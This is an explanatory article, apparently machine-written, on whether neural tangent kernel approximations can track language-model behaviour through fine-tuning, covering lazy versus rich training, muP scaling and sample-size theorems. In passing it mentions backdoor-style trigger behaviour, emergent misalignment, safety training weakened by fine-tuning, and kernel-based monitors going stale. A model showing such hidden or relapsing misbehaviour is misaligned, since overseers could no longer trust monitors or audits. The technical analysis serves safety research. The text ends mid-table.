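# Can kernel approximations describe the safety-relevant behaviour of language models that learn features?

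## Kernels, linear approximation and learned features

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity between two inputs to a neural network. It is large when training the network on one input would strongly change its output on the other. The idea comes from the theory of very wide networks, where it gives a formula for calculating, before training starts, what a network will compute after training. Researchers have since applied it to language models to predict the results of fine-tuning, score how uncertain a model should be, and flag inputs or training examples that resemble known bad ones.

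All of these tools rely on a calculation made at one particular setting of the network's parameters. Suppose a developer builds one, such as a monitor for harmful requests, and then fine-tunes the model. If fine-tuning barely changes the kernel, the monitor still describes the model, and the developer saves a good deal of computing by not rebuilding it. If fine-tuning changes what the network computes internally, the monitor describes the model as it was before fine-tuning, not the one now in use.

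A neural network is a function f(x; w) of an input x and a list w of adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The gradient ∇f(x; w) lists, for each weight, the change in the output per small change in that weight. Training measures the network's error on some examples, called the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. During training, the network forms features, which are internal quantities that it computes from an input and uses to produce its output.

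Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own responses, and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check, such as having the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning less computationally demanding by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices.

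### The linearized model and its kernel

Close to a point, a smooth curve looks like its tangent line. The same holds for a network as a function of its weights. Around a starting point w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up. The right-hand side is the linearized model. It is a straight line in the weights, though it can still be a very crooked function of the input. Training it amounts to choosing how much to rely on each entry of ∇f(x; w₀), and those entries never change. In that sense the linearized model has features, but it cannot learn new ones.

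The NTK compares two inputs through their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) computed on an actual finite network at specified weights. The weights need not be random. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) points out that the kernel makes sense at any weights, including those of a pretrained model.

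A network with two weights shows how a linear approximation can fail when the weights move far from their starting values. The network computes f = a·b·x, where b turns the input x into an internal feature bx and a turns that feature into the output. The slope of f is bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b, so the kernel for inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)·x·x′. If both weights start at 1, the linearized model is (a + b − 1)·x. At a = b = 1.1, its prediction of 1.2x is close to the true output of 1.21x. When both weights reach 3, the linearized model predicts 5x but the true output is 9x, and the kernel is nine times its starting value.

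With one input channel, the kernel changes only in scale. If the network has a second channel with its own pair of weights, and training enlarges only the first pair, inputs that agree in the first channel become more similar under the kernel than they were before. This change in similarity is a simple example of feature learning.

### What one training step does

A short derivation shows why the kernel matters. Let u be a training example with correct answer y, and let x be another input whose output we want to study. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on u. For the squared loss ½(f(u; w) − y)², g is the error f(u; w) − y.

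1. Gradient descent moves the weights by −η · g · ∇f(u; w). This is the chain rule: the slope of the loss in the output, times the slope of the output in the weights.
2. For a small step, the output on x changes by about ∇f(x; w) times that movement of the weights. This is the tangent-line approximation again.
3. Substituting the movement into the second line gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η · g · K(x, u)

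Training on one example changes the network's output on another by approximately the learning rate η, times the error on the first example, times the kernel between the two. The approximation omits terms of order η², which are negligible for a small enough step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis by Ren, illustrates the formula on handwritten digits. One deliberately large step on a picture of a 4 also raised the network's probability of answering "4" to a picture of a 9, but hardly affected its answer to a picture of a 0.

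For a language model, the kernel between two inputs is a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, because the model outputs a score for every token. A response also has many positions, and each interacts with every position in the training text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of the answer to keep the problem manageable.

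The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step using the history of its gradients. For the early part of Adam training, Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel, which replaces the training example's slopes with their signs. They also cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

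### If the kernel stays fixed

The one-step formula holds at whatever weights the network has at that moment. To say anything about the end of training, one has to add up many steps, and K may differ at each of them. If it does not, the problem becomes easy. Under squared loss the rate at which the errors shrink is a fixed matrix times the errors themselves. This is a linear differential equation, and its solution is a set of exponential decays. Write X for the training inputs and Y for their correct answers. Once training has converged, the output on any x is

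f(x) = f(x; w₀) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (Y − f(X; w₀))

This is kernel regression on the starting network's errors. K(x, X) lists the similarities between the new input and each training input. K(X, X) lists the similarities among the training inputs, and its inverse corrects for training inputs that resemble one another. The prediction is the starting network's output plus a similarity-weighted combination of its initial errors on the training inputs. The formula applies when K(X, X) is invertible and the training steps are small, and it can be computed without training the network.

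Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays constant throughout training when the network's layers are infinitely wide. The proof covers fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities and random Gaussian initial weights, where each layer's output is scaled by one over the square root of its width. In the infinite-width limit, the initial kernel is the same for every random draw of the weights and depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of those weights. Each hidden unit moves less as the layers widen, but there are so many units that their combined movement still changes the output. The network fits the patterns with the largest kernel eigenvalues first, which Jacot and colleagues offer as a reason for stopping training early.

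Real networks have finite width, so it matters how quickly they approach the infinite-width limit as width grows. In the experiments of Jacot and colleagues, the kernel of a network 500 units wide grew visibly over 200 steps, while at 10,000 units it barely changed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained three-layer networks on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps and found that the relative change in the kernel fell roughly in proportion to one over the width. They also showed that the linear approximation of wide networks holds regardless of the loss, although the closed formula depends on it. This dependence is important for language models, whose usual loss is cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct token).

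Theorists call training lazy when the kernel and features hardly change, and rich when the features change substantially and the kernel changes with them. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, observe that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that adapting the kernel to the task can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. The regime depends on the scale of the output and the learning rate as well as the network's width. A scaling rule called maximal update parametrization (muP) keeps even very wide networks learning features.

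### Three claims that go by the same name

People mean different things when they say that "the NTK describes" a language model, and much of the disagreement about kernels comes from confusing these meanings.

The strongest claim is that a model can be linearized around its random initial weights. For a language model, this would mean that all of pretraining is kernel regression with a kernel fixed before training begins. Jacot and colleagues' theorem is about this case. Their limiting kernel depends only on the architecture and the initialization, so it cannot contain anything learned from text.

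Linearizing around a pretrained model is a more modest proposal. The developer computes the kernel after pretraining, so it includes whatever features the model has already learned, and the approximation assumes only that fine-tuning adds little to them. Malladi and colleagues give two conditions for this "kernel behavior". Each update must change the output by roughly the amount the linear approximation gives, and the gradients must stay close to their values before fine-tuning. A model can meet the first condition and fail the second, because many small, locally linear steps can add up to a large change in the model.

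The 2018 theorem does not guarantee these conditions for pretrained models, whose weights are not randomly drawn. Malladi and colleagues assume that, with a suitable prompt, the new task is close to one that pretraining has already solved. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) instead add a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights and prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version. Other work mostly assumes that the fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones. For example, *EnchTable* (2025), a method for transferring safety behaviour into fine-tuned models, relies on the linear approximation, describes it as valid for infinitesimally small updates, and gives fine-tuning as an example of such updates. Whether the updates in a given fine-tuning run are small enough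 for the approximation to hold has to be measured.

The weakest claim is that the current kernel describes the current step. It follows from the derivation above and holds for any differentiable network, lazy or rich, as long as the step is small. It predicts much less than the stronger claims, because forecasting a thousand steps ahead would require the kernels at all the steps in between, which a developer only has after training.

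Some assumptions fall between a fixed kernel and one that must be recomputed at every step. Ren's thesis assumes only that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable, for instance in its ranking. In the digit experiment, the size of the kernel changed a great deal after the thirtieth pass through the data, while the ranking mostly held. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a similar assumption in their theory of how safety training wears off, which they limit to SFT with modest amounts of data. A monitor that only ranks examples would still work after the ninefold growth of the kernel in the two-weight network, but a score with a fixed numerical threshold would not.

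Another variant uses the kernel from the end of training in the regression formula. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a 2025 forum post, distinguishes this from the lazy-regime result because it is a conjecture that seems to hold in some cases but has no general proof. The variant is appealing because a kernel computed late in training can reflect learned features. In a small network trained on modular addition, a second group of large eigenvalues appeared in the kernel at about the ninetieth pass through the data, just as the network abruptly began to answer unseen problems correctly. The patterns in that group matched features the network is known to use for the task. But developers can compute this kernel only after training, so they can use it to help explain a model but not to predict what training will produce.

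Evidence for one of these claims is therefore often irrelevant to another. For example, showing that pretraining learns features refutes linearization around random weights, but does not establish whether a week of LoRA training changes the kernel at all.

### What the approximation has to get right

For safety, an approximation has to capture several specific behaviours. The most familiar is refusing harmful requests. Another is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces harmful behaviour far beyond them. A third is hidden conditional behaviour, in which the model acts normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A fourth is honest uncertainty, which means that a model's expressed confidence should fall where it lacks knowledge. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that fine-tuning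 can damage honest uncertainty by leading a model to answer one question with phrases or facts from the training response to another.

Some safety-relevant behaviour is fairly easy to measure. Huang and colleagues define an alignment score as the probability, averaged over prompts, that the model gives an acceptable answer. In practice, they use a second model to judge the responses, then calculate the share of safe responses to malicious prompts and the share of misaligned responses to 44 prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour.

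Most tests of kernel approximations have measured accuracy on ordinary tasks rather than safety-relevant behaviour. Malladi and colleagues used 14 language tasks, typically ones where the model fills in a single word such as "great" or "terrible". They were inspired by work on images by Wei and colleagues, in which kernel regression came within six percentage points of the accuracy of real fine-tuning. A six-point gap is respectable for a theory of why fine-tuning works, but an approximation with that much error would give almost no assurance about refusals.

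Part of the problem is that the inputs that matter for safety are rare. If a trigger occurs in ten of 10,000 test prompts, an approximation that gets all ten wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy. Accuracy also measures only whether the chosen answer is right, while safety often depends on answers the model is unlikely to give. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a harmful reply to a request from 0.1% to 2%. Over a million such requests, the number of harmful replies rises from 1,000 to 20,000, but a test that checks only the most likely reply detects no change because that reply is still a refusal.

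The content of the fine-tuning data doesn't offer much reassurance either. *NeST* (2026), which proposes tuning only the neurons most relevant to safety, notes that LoRA fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless. Task accuracy may well rise then, as the approximation predicted, while refusals deteriorate unobserved. Even direct tests of behaviour can miss problems. Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone, because a misaligned model that later training has restored to good behaviour may behave badly again after only a few training steps on bad data.

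There are three main views on whether kernels can describe the safety-relevant behaviour of language models that learn features. The first is that a fixed kernel can't, because this behaviour depends on learned features and a fixed kernel rules out learning them. The second is that a model learns its features in pretraining and its kernel then changes little during fine-tuning, so a developer can compute the pretrained model's kernel once and keep using it. The third is that a kernel describes a model well at one moment, but the developer has to recompute it as the model changes.

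## What decides whether training changes a network's features

Whether training is lazy or rich depends on the output scale, initial weight size, learning rate, width, depth and training time. Developers often decide this unintentionally, because they choose these settings for other reasons.

### Output scale and initial weights

The two-weight network from the previous section shows the effect. With weights u and v, it computes f(x) = u·v·x. Its slope is uv and its kernel is (u² + v²)·x·x′. In this example, fitting the training data requires a slope 3 higher than the initial one. Both weights start equal, and gradient descent keeps them equal.

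If u = v = 1 at the start, training raises the slope from 1 to 4 and both weights end at 2. The kernel's coefficient grows from 2 to 8. At those final weights the linearized model has a slope of 3, so it misses a third of the change. If u = v = 10 at the start, training raises the slope from 100 to 103 and both weights end at about 10.15. The kernel's coefficient grows by only 3%, and the linearized model has a slope of 102.98. Larger weights need to move less because a change in one is multiplied by the other. Moving u by 0.1 changes the slope by 1 when v is 10, but by only 0.1 when v is 1.

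Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this comparison into a general test. They ask how much the loss falls in one gradient step and how much the network's gradients change in the same step, both in relative terms. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the gradients have changed appreciably. For the squared loss, this is guaranteed when

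κ = (distance to the target outputs) × (curvature) / (gradient size)²

is much smaller than 1. Curvature here means the size of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the example the distance is 3 and the curvature is 1 for both starting points, but the squared gradient size is 2 for the small weights and 200 for the large ones. So κ is 1.5 in the first case and 0.015 in the second. The test works in one direction only, since training can turn out lazy even when κ is large.

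Multiplying the network's output by a constant α has the same effect as enlarging the initial weights. In the model 100·(uv − 1)·x, u and v both start at 1, and subtracting 1 makes the initial output zero. The model gains a slope of 3 when uv rises from 1 to only 1.03, so the kernel again changes by 3%. Multiplying both initial weights by 10 matches an output scale of 100 because the output is a product of two weights. In a network with q layers, no bias terms and a nonlinearity such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), multiplying every initial weight by λ multiplies the output scale by λ^q. Doubling the initial weights of such a network with ten layers therefore raises its output scale about a thousandfold. A larger output scale pushes the network towards lazy training as long as the initial output stays bounded.

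Researchers use the scale of a network's output to control how much training changes its features. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) subtracts the initial output, multiplies the difference by α and divides the learning rate by α². The learning rate is divided because the kernel grows by a factor of α², which would otherwise speed up training by the same factor.

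Chizat and colleagues stress that lazy training doesn't require a large network, since almost any smooth model can train lazily with a suitable output scale α. They also doubt that lazy training explains why deep networks work, and they tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The accuracy of the image network VGG-11 fell and then levelled off as they raised α from 1 to ten million. A widened version scored 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% when made lazy, while older linear methods with hand-designed or random features scored above 82%. However, the lazy network reached only 61% on its own training images. Its linearized version was badly conditioned, meaning it learned some patterns extremely slowly, so part of the gap comes from slow fitting rather than the absence of feature learning.

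### Learning rate and training time

When the steps are small, the learning rate sets only the speed of training, and the weights follow nearly the same path at any rate. Large steps are different. In the two-weight network, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output for a training example with x = 1. One step with learning rate η changes the product uv by

−ηg(u² + v²) + η²g²uv

The first term is the kernel's prediction. The second term appears because both weights change at once, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

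*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (Wang, Engel and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the learning rate and optimizer can matter. The experiments trained a network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 synthetic examples, always from the same initial weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, left the overall spread of the kernel's eigenvalues unchanged and gave a test error of 0.37. At a rate of 22, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, its eigenvector aligned with the function that had generated the data, and the test error fell to 0.24. Adam changed the eigenvalues more and reached a test error of 0.21. Regression with the initial kernel had a test error of 0.32, so the network trained at the small rate did worse than its own linearized version. An unchanged spread of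 eigenvalues is weaker evidence of laziness than an unchanged kernel, because the eigenvectors could still rotate.

Features can also change more when training runs longer. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between a network and its linearized version by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks as the output scale rises. For more general losses, including cross-entropy, the constants in their bound can grow exponentially with training time. A network can thus be lazy early in training and rich later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* uses this shift to explain grokking, the abrupt, late improvement on unseen problems that the modular-addition network showed in the previous section.

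### Why wide networks can be lazy, and why they need not be

Width is the control that people most often connect with the NTK, because Jacot and colleagues' theorem is about infinitely wide networks. Their result depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change as the network gets wider. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work this out for a network with one hidden layer of n units:

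f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and φ(uᵢx) is the feature that unit i computes. The factor 1/√n is the NTK scaling. The initial weights are random with mean zero and a typical size of 1, and the learning rate does not depend on n.

1. At the start, the sum has n terms of random sign, which largely cancel. The sum is of order √n, so the output is of order 1.
2. The slope of the output with respect to uᵢ is (1/√n)·vᵢ·φ′(uᵢx)·x, which is of order 1/√n. One gradient step therefore moves uᵢ, and with it the feature, by order 1/√n.
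3. Each unit's movement changes the output by (1/√n)·vᵢ times the change in its feature. That change already contains vᵢ, so the product contains vᵢ², which cannot be negative. The n contributions, each of order 1/n, add up to a change of order 1.

The network can therefore learn while each of its features hardly changes. At a width of 10,000, a typical feature changes by about a hundredth of its size, up to a constant factor. In the limit of large width n, the similarity between two inputs' features stays at its initial value during training, and so does the NTK.

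For one hidden layer, muP replaces the factor 1/√n with 1/n and multiplies the learning rate by n. The slope with respect to uᵢ falls to order 1/n, but the learning rate is n times larger, so each feature moves by order 1 at any width. The output also changes by order 1, since it is now an average of n changes of that size.

The NTK-scaled network is the muP network with its output multiplied by √n and its learning rate divided by n. The multiplier is the output scale α discussed earlier, set to √n. Widening a network under NTK scaling therefore also raises its output scale, and the larger output scale makes the network lazy. Chizat and colleagues reach the same conclusion from κ, which tends to zero as width grows if the output is scaled by 1/√n, but need not if it is scaled by 1/n.

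St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object that "lazy" is too strong a word even for the NTK case. They find that as width grows, each unit's movement shrinks to zero, but the combined length of the movements does not. This agrees with the calculation above, because n movements of size 1/√n form a vector whose length is of order 1. But the feature vector itself has length about √n, so the relative change still goes to zero.

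Deeper networks need a separate rule for each type of layer. The table gives these rules for hidden layers of width n and a fixed number of inputs and outputs, with the factors in front of the sums folded into the weights. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) lists the muP rules, and the NTK columns follow from Yang and Hu's definitions. "Constant" means the setting does not change with width.

| Weights | NTK: initial variance | NTK: SGD rate | muP: initial variance | muP: SGD rate | muP: Adam rate |
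|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | constant | n | constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

muP requires one more change for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It divides attention scores, which determine how much each token uses information from the others, by the dimension of the vectors being compared instead of by its square root.

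Standard scaling, the default in common software, uses the initial variances in the NTK columns but one learning rate for all layers. After one step, the change in the output layer's weights is aligned with the features they multiply, so the output moves by about n times the learning rate. To keep this bounded, the learning rate has to fall like 1/n. The hidden features then move by only 1/√n, and the network becomes lazy in the wide limit. muP avoids this by starting the output weights smaller and giving the other layers larger updates.

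Yang and Hu prove that, at infinite width, either a network's features change during training or the network follows kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. This holds for every rule that scales initial weights, multipliers and learning rates by powers of the width, provided training neither blows up nor leaves the network's output unchanged. The theorem covers fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinearities, trained by SGD for a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that muP is the only stable rule of this kind that meets the paper's condition for feature learning, and extends the result to transformers and Adam.

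### What learning-rate transfer shows

muP became popular for a practical reason. Finding a good learning rate takes many trial runs, which are too expensive for a large model. Under muP, a developer can tune a narrow model and use the same settings for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for an image classifier under standard scaling shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under muP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

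The same paper tried this on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the settings of a model with 40 million parameters and copied them to the large one. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining, and the resulting model beat the published model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. The comparison was imperfect because the new model used a different form of attention from the retrained baseline, and the researchers ran the new model at higher numerical precision after repeated failures.

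Transfer of this kind supports the calculation behind muP. If the updates to some layers shrank or exploded with width, the best learning rate should shift, as it does under standard scaling. But two networks can share the same best learning rate while computing quite different functions. If the larger model computed the same function as the smaller one, there would be no reason to train it, and transfer would be of little use. *Tensor Programs V* treats it as a puzzle that the best settings converge at modest widths while the learned function keeps improving, which the theory did not explain in 2022.

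Lavie and colleagues point to successful transfer without muP, under standard scaling with a separate learning rate for each type of layer. They also note that muP sometimes misses the best settings, and that the small model should not be too small, though a width of about 500 is often enough in practice. We therefore cannot infer how far the kernel moved in a large model from the fact that its developer copied learning rates from a small one.

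The evidence is also mostly about pretraining. *Tensor Programs V* excludes settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, and warns that the method may fall short for fine-tuning on small datasets. Even when a model was pretrained with muP, fine-tuning can change its features a great deal or hardly at all.

### Depth

A transformer passes its features through L blocks, each of which adds a correction to what it receives. The corrections have to shrink as L grows, or their sum becomes too large. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares multiplying each correction by 1/√L with multiplying it by 1/L. Both keep the features stable and let them change during training, but they differ in how nonlinear each block remains.

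A block that multiplies its input x by two weights, as in u·v·x, shows why. When both weights change, the block's output changes by a first-order part, which the linearized block captures, and a second-order part, which contains the product of the two weight changes. For all L layers together to change the features by order 1, each layer should contribute about 1/L.

With the factor 1/√L, each weight has to move by about 1/√L. The first-order part is 1/√L × 1/√L = 1/L, and the second-order part is 1/√L × 1/√L × 1/√L, which is smaller by a factor of √L, so each block in a very deep network behaves like its linearized version. With the factor 1/L, each weight moves by order 1, both parts are of order 1/L, and the block stays nonlinear at any depth. Dey and colleagues call the second rule CompleteP because it keeps every layer learning in this sense.

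Dey and colleagues tested depths from 2 to 128 layers, and only CompleteP kept the same best learning rate throughout. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings, it needed 11.8% less computation than muP at the best shape and 34.4% less in a model with 179 layers. The factor 1/√L did worse than plain muP in both cases. Dey and colleagues suggest loss of nonlinearity as a possible explanation. Poor transfer of the learning rate probably also accounts for some of the difference.

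Under the 1/√L rule, each block is lazy in this sense because it becomes linear in its own weights, but the features that reach the last layer still change by order 1. A deep model can therefore contain nearly linear blocks without being a kernel machine as a whole. A monitor built on one layer's kernel could become outdated at a different rate from one built on the whole network's kernel.

St-Arnaud and colleagues explain that as a fully connected network gets deeper, regression with its infinite-width kernel tends to give the same prediction for every new input. They can prevent this by choosing the depth and stopping time based on the size of the dataset. If depth is large relative to width, the initial kernel varies strongly from one random draw of the weights to the next, and the fixed kernel of the 2018 theorem no longer describes the network.

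### Large learning rates under standard scaling

Standard scaling works well in practice for wide models, although theory predicts that their training will be either lazy or divergent. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, call it the dominant practice for large models, with a single learning rate that developers retune at each size. They observe that the best learning rate commonly falls like 1/√n as the width n grows, much more slowly than the 1/n that the theory requires for stability.

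They tested two explanations and rejected both. The first was that weight updates stop lining up with the features during long training, which would make the output grow less than predicted. In transformers, the alignment did weaken over about 2,000 batches, but by nearly the same amount at different widths. The second was that training blows up briefly and then settles in a flatter region. In a simple linear network under standard scaling, training could not recover this way at learning rates above order 1/n.

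They attribute this to the loss function. With the squared loss, the slope g is the error, so an output that is far too large produces a huge correction, then a larger one. Cross-entropy first converts the network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Its slope is a difference between probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1, so the updates stay bounded even if the logits grow with width.

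For fully connected networks trained by SGD with cross-entropy, Haas and colleagues prove that training stays stable for learning rates up to order 1/√n. Between 1/n and 1/√n, the logits diverge as the network widens, but the loss, gradients and hidden features remain bounded. At 1/√n, the hidden features change by an amount that does not shrink with width. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a rate of 1/n moves the features by 1/√n, so a rate √n times larger moves them by order 1. Experiments with Adam and with small GPT-style language models followed the predicted pattern.

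This weakens any argument that standard scaling makes training lazy. It also removes an apparent conflict with Yang and Hu, whose theorem counts diverging logits as instability and so excludes the regime in which Haas and colleagues find feature learning. However, a network can train stably while its logits grow with width, and larger logits push its probabilities towards 0 and 1, so stable training does not ensure that its confidence is well calibrated.

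### What this means for wide language models

Width alone does not make a language model lazy. Under muP, its features change by a similar amount at every width, and under standard scaling they can do the same if the learning rate is large enough. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) instead assumes that over-parameterization confines language models to the kernel regime. This assumption makes the mathematics of transformers manageable, but it is not evidence that trained language models stay in that regime. Yang presents the resulting law as a lazy baseline that theories with feature learning should improve on.

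Public information about the scaling rules behind current models is incomplete. Haas and colleagues cite OLMo, an openly documented model family, as using standard scaling with one tuned learning rate. Dey and colleagues report that many models keep their width at about 100 times their depth, following a 2020 study that used standard scaling. They also report that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers. These papers do not establish which initial variances and layer-by-layer learning rates the leading closed models use.

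Even full disclosure would not be enough to tell whether a particular model was lazy. A scaling rule describes how settings change across a family of models, and *Tensor Programs V* points out that at any single width, muP and standard scaling can be identical up to a choice of constants. Whether a model is lazy also depends on the number of training steps and the distance to the target.

Fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained weights, so it can fall in a different regime from pretraining. Suppose that pretraining takes the two-weight network from u = v = 1 to u = v = 2, quadrupling its kernel. If fine-tuning then has to raise the slope only from 4 to 4.1, the kernel grows by 2.5% and the model linearized at the pretrained weights is almost exact. Malladi and colleagues assume this kind of closeness for well-prompted models. If fine-tuning has to raise the slope from 4 to 7, the kernel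 grows by 75%.

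## The case that a fixed kernel misses what language models learn

Pretraining gives a language model reusable features, so developers can teach it a new task with far fewer examples than training from scratch would need. With a kernel fixed at random initial weights, the features never change, so pretraining cannot build any for later tasks to use.

### Transfer between tasks

A 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, makes this argument about infinitely wide networks under NTK scaling. It extends the argument to Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that also predict from a fixed similarity function. For the NTK, it runs as follows:

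1. At infinite width, each hidden unit computes the same function after training as before.
2. A detector for cars or for a point of grammar would therefore have to exist among the random units at the start, which is very unlikely for anything complicated.
3. Training on a first task changes only how the output combines these fixed features.
4. Fine-tuning on a second task then uses the same kernel as training from scratch would. The first task affects only where the regression starts.

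The kernel regression formula makes the last step precise. Let f₁(x) be the pretrained network's output, X the new task's training inputs and Y their correct answers. With an unchanged kernel K, the fine-tuned output is

f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y + [f₁(x) − K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · f₁(X)]

The first term is what a network whose output starts at zero would predict without any pretraining. The bracket is everything that pretraining adds, which is the part of the old function that kernel regression on the new inputs would not reproduce.

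This leftover part can help or hurt. Suppose the pretrained network outputs +1 for pictures that contain eyes, and the new task requires −1 for them. If a new picture with eyes has zero kernel similarity to every new training picture, the output stays at +1, an error of 2. A network without pretraining would output 0, an error of 1. If the network had learned an eye detector, reversing the sign of one output weight would be enough to correct the error.

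The post originally claimed that kernel models cannot transfer at all. In the comments, johnswentworth pointed out that when several solutions fit the data, the starting point can affect which one training reaches. The author agreed and settled on a weaker claim, that a fixed kernel does the least transfer possible. For learning to transfer between two tasks that involve eyes, eyes must affect the answer in the same way in both.

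Johnswentworth also doubted that single units are where to look for features, since interpretability researchers often find them in weighted combinations of many units. The author conceded that some combinations, such as those that follow the output, change noticeably even at infinite width, but argued that almost all do not. These exceptions do little to make transfer possible, because the formula above depends on the features only through the kernel, which stays constant even when those combinations change.

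A broader objection was that kernels seemed to perform about as well as ordinary networks on single tasks. If so, transfer would have to work for reasons unrelated to what makes networks good at their original task, which johnswentworth found implausible. The author replied that kernels don't match networks on harder tasks, and cited an experiment that compared trained networks with regression on their empirical kernels. The gap in accuracy was 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Widening the networks closed only part of the gap. Johnswentworth moved moderately towards the author's view. The one transfer experiment they discussed, by Maddox and colleagues, used the kernel of an already trained network, so it doesn't test a kernel fixed before training.

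### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

Theorems about sample size quantify this disadvantage. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on what a kernel can learn from n training inputs drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. The result applies to rotationally invariant kernels, which depend only on the inner product of their two inputs: K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d), where h is square-integrable. The NTK of an infinitely wide, fully connected network has this form at any depth if the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero.

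Split the target function f into q, its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and the remainder s. Let R(f) be the smallest average squared error on new inputs that any predictor of the form a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) can reach. Fix a whole number ℓ and a small δ > 0. If

n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ)

then for every ε > 0, with probability approaching 1 as d grows,

|R(f) − R(q) − ‖s‖²| ≤ ε · ‖f‖ · ‖s‖

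where ‖f‖² is the average of f² over the inputs. R(q) cannot be negative, so the error is at least about ‖s‖². With well under d³ examples, then, the kernel learns essentially nothing about the cubic part of a target. The coefficients a₁ to aₙ in this bound are the best possible ones, chosen with full knowledge of f, so a different loss function or more regularization cannot beat it.

A polynomial in 1,000 variables can have about 167 million different cubic terms. A rotationally invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so it cannot give extra weight to the few terms that matter. With n examples, it has only n adjustable coefficients to cover all the terms.

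For d = 1,000, a degree-3 target and δ = 0.1, the theorem's threshold is 1,000^2.9, or about 500 million examples. The threshold applies even to the target x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on a single coordinate. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A network that learns features can do much better if the target depends on only r of the d directions. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, prove that for a target of degree p, about

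d²r + d·r^p

examples are enough. Their inputs are Gaussian, which in high dimensions is close to uniform on the sphere, and their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. They train it in two stages:

1. They subtract the constant and linear parts of the answers, then take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with enough weight decay to erase the initial values.
2. They redraw the biases at random, freeze the hidden weights and train only the output weights.

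To leading order, the first stage turns each hidden weight vector w into a multiple of Hw, where H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. Multiplying by H maps every vector into the span of the r relevant directions, so the hidden units now respond to those directions. The second stage is regression with fixed random features in r dimensions instead of d.

The table shows the results for d = 1,000 and p = 3, omitting constants, logarithms and a factor for how unevenly the target curves along the relevant directions.

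| Learner | Examples needed | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
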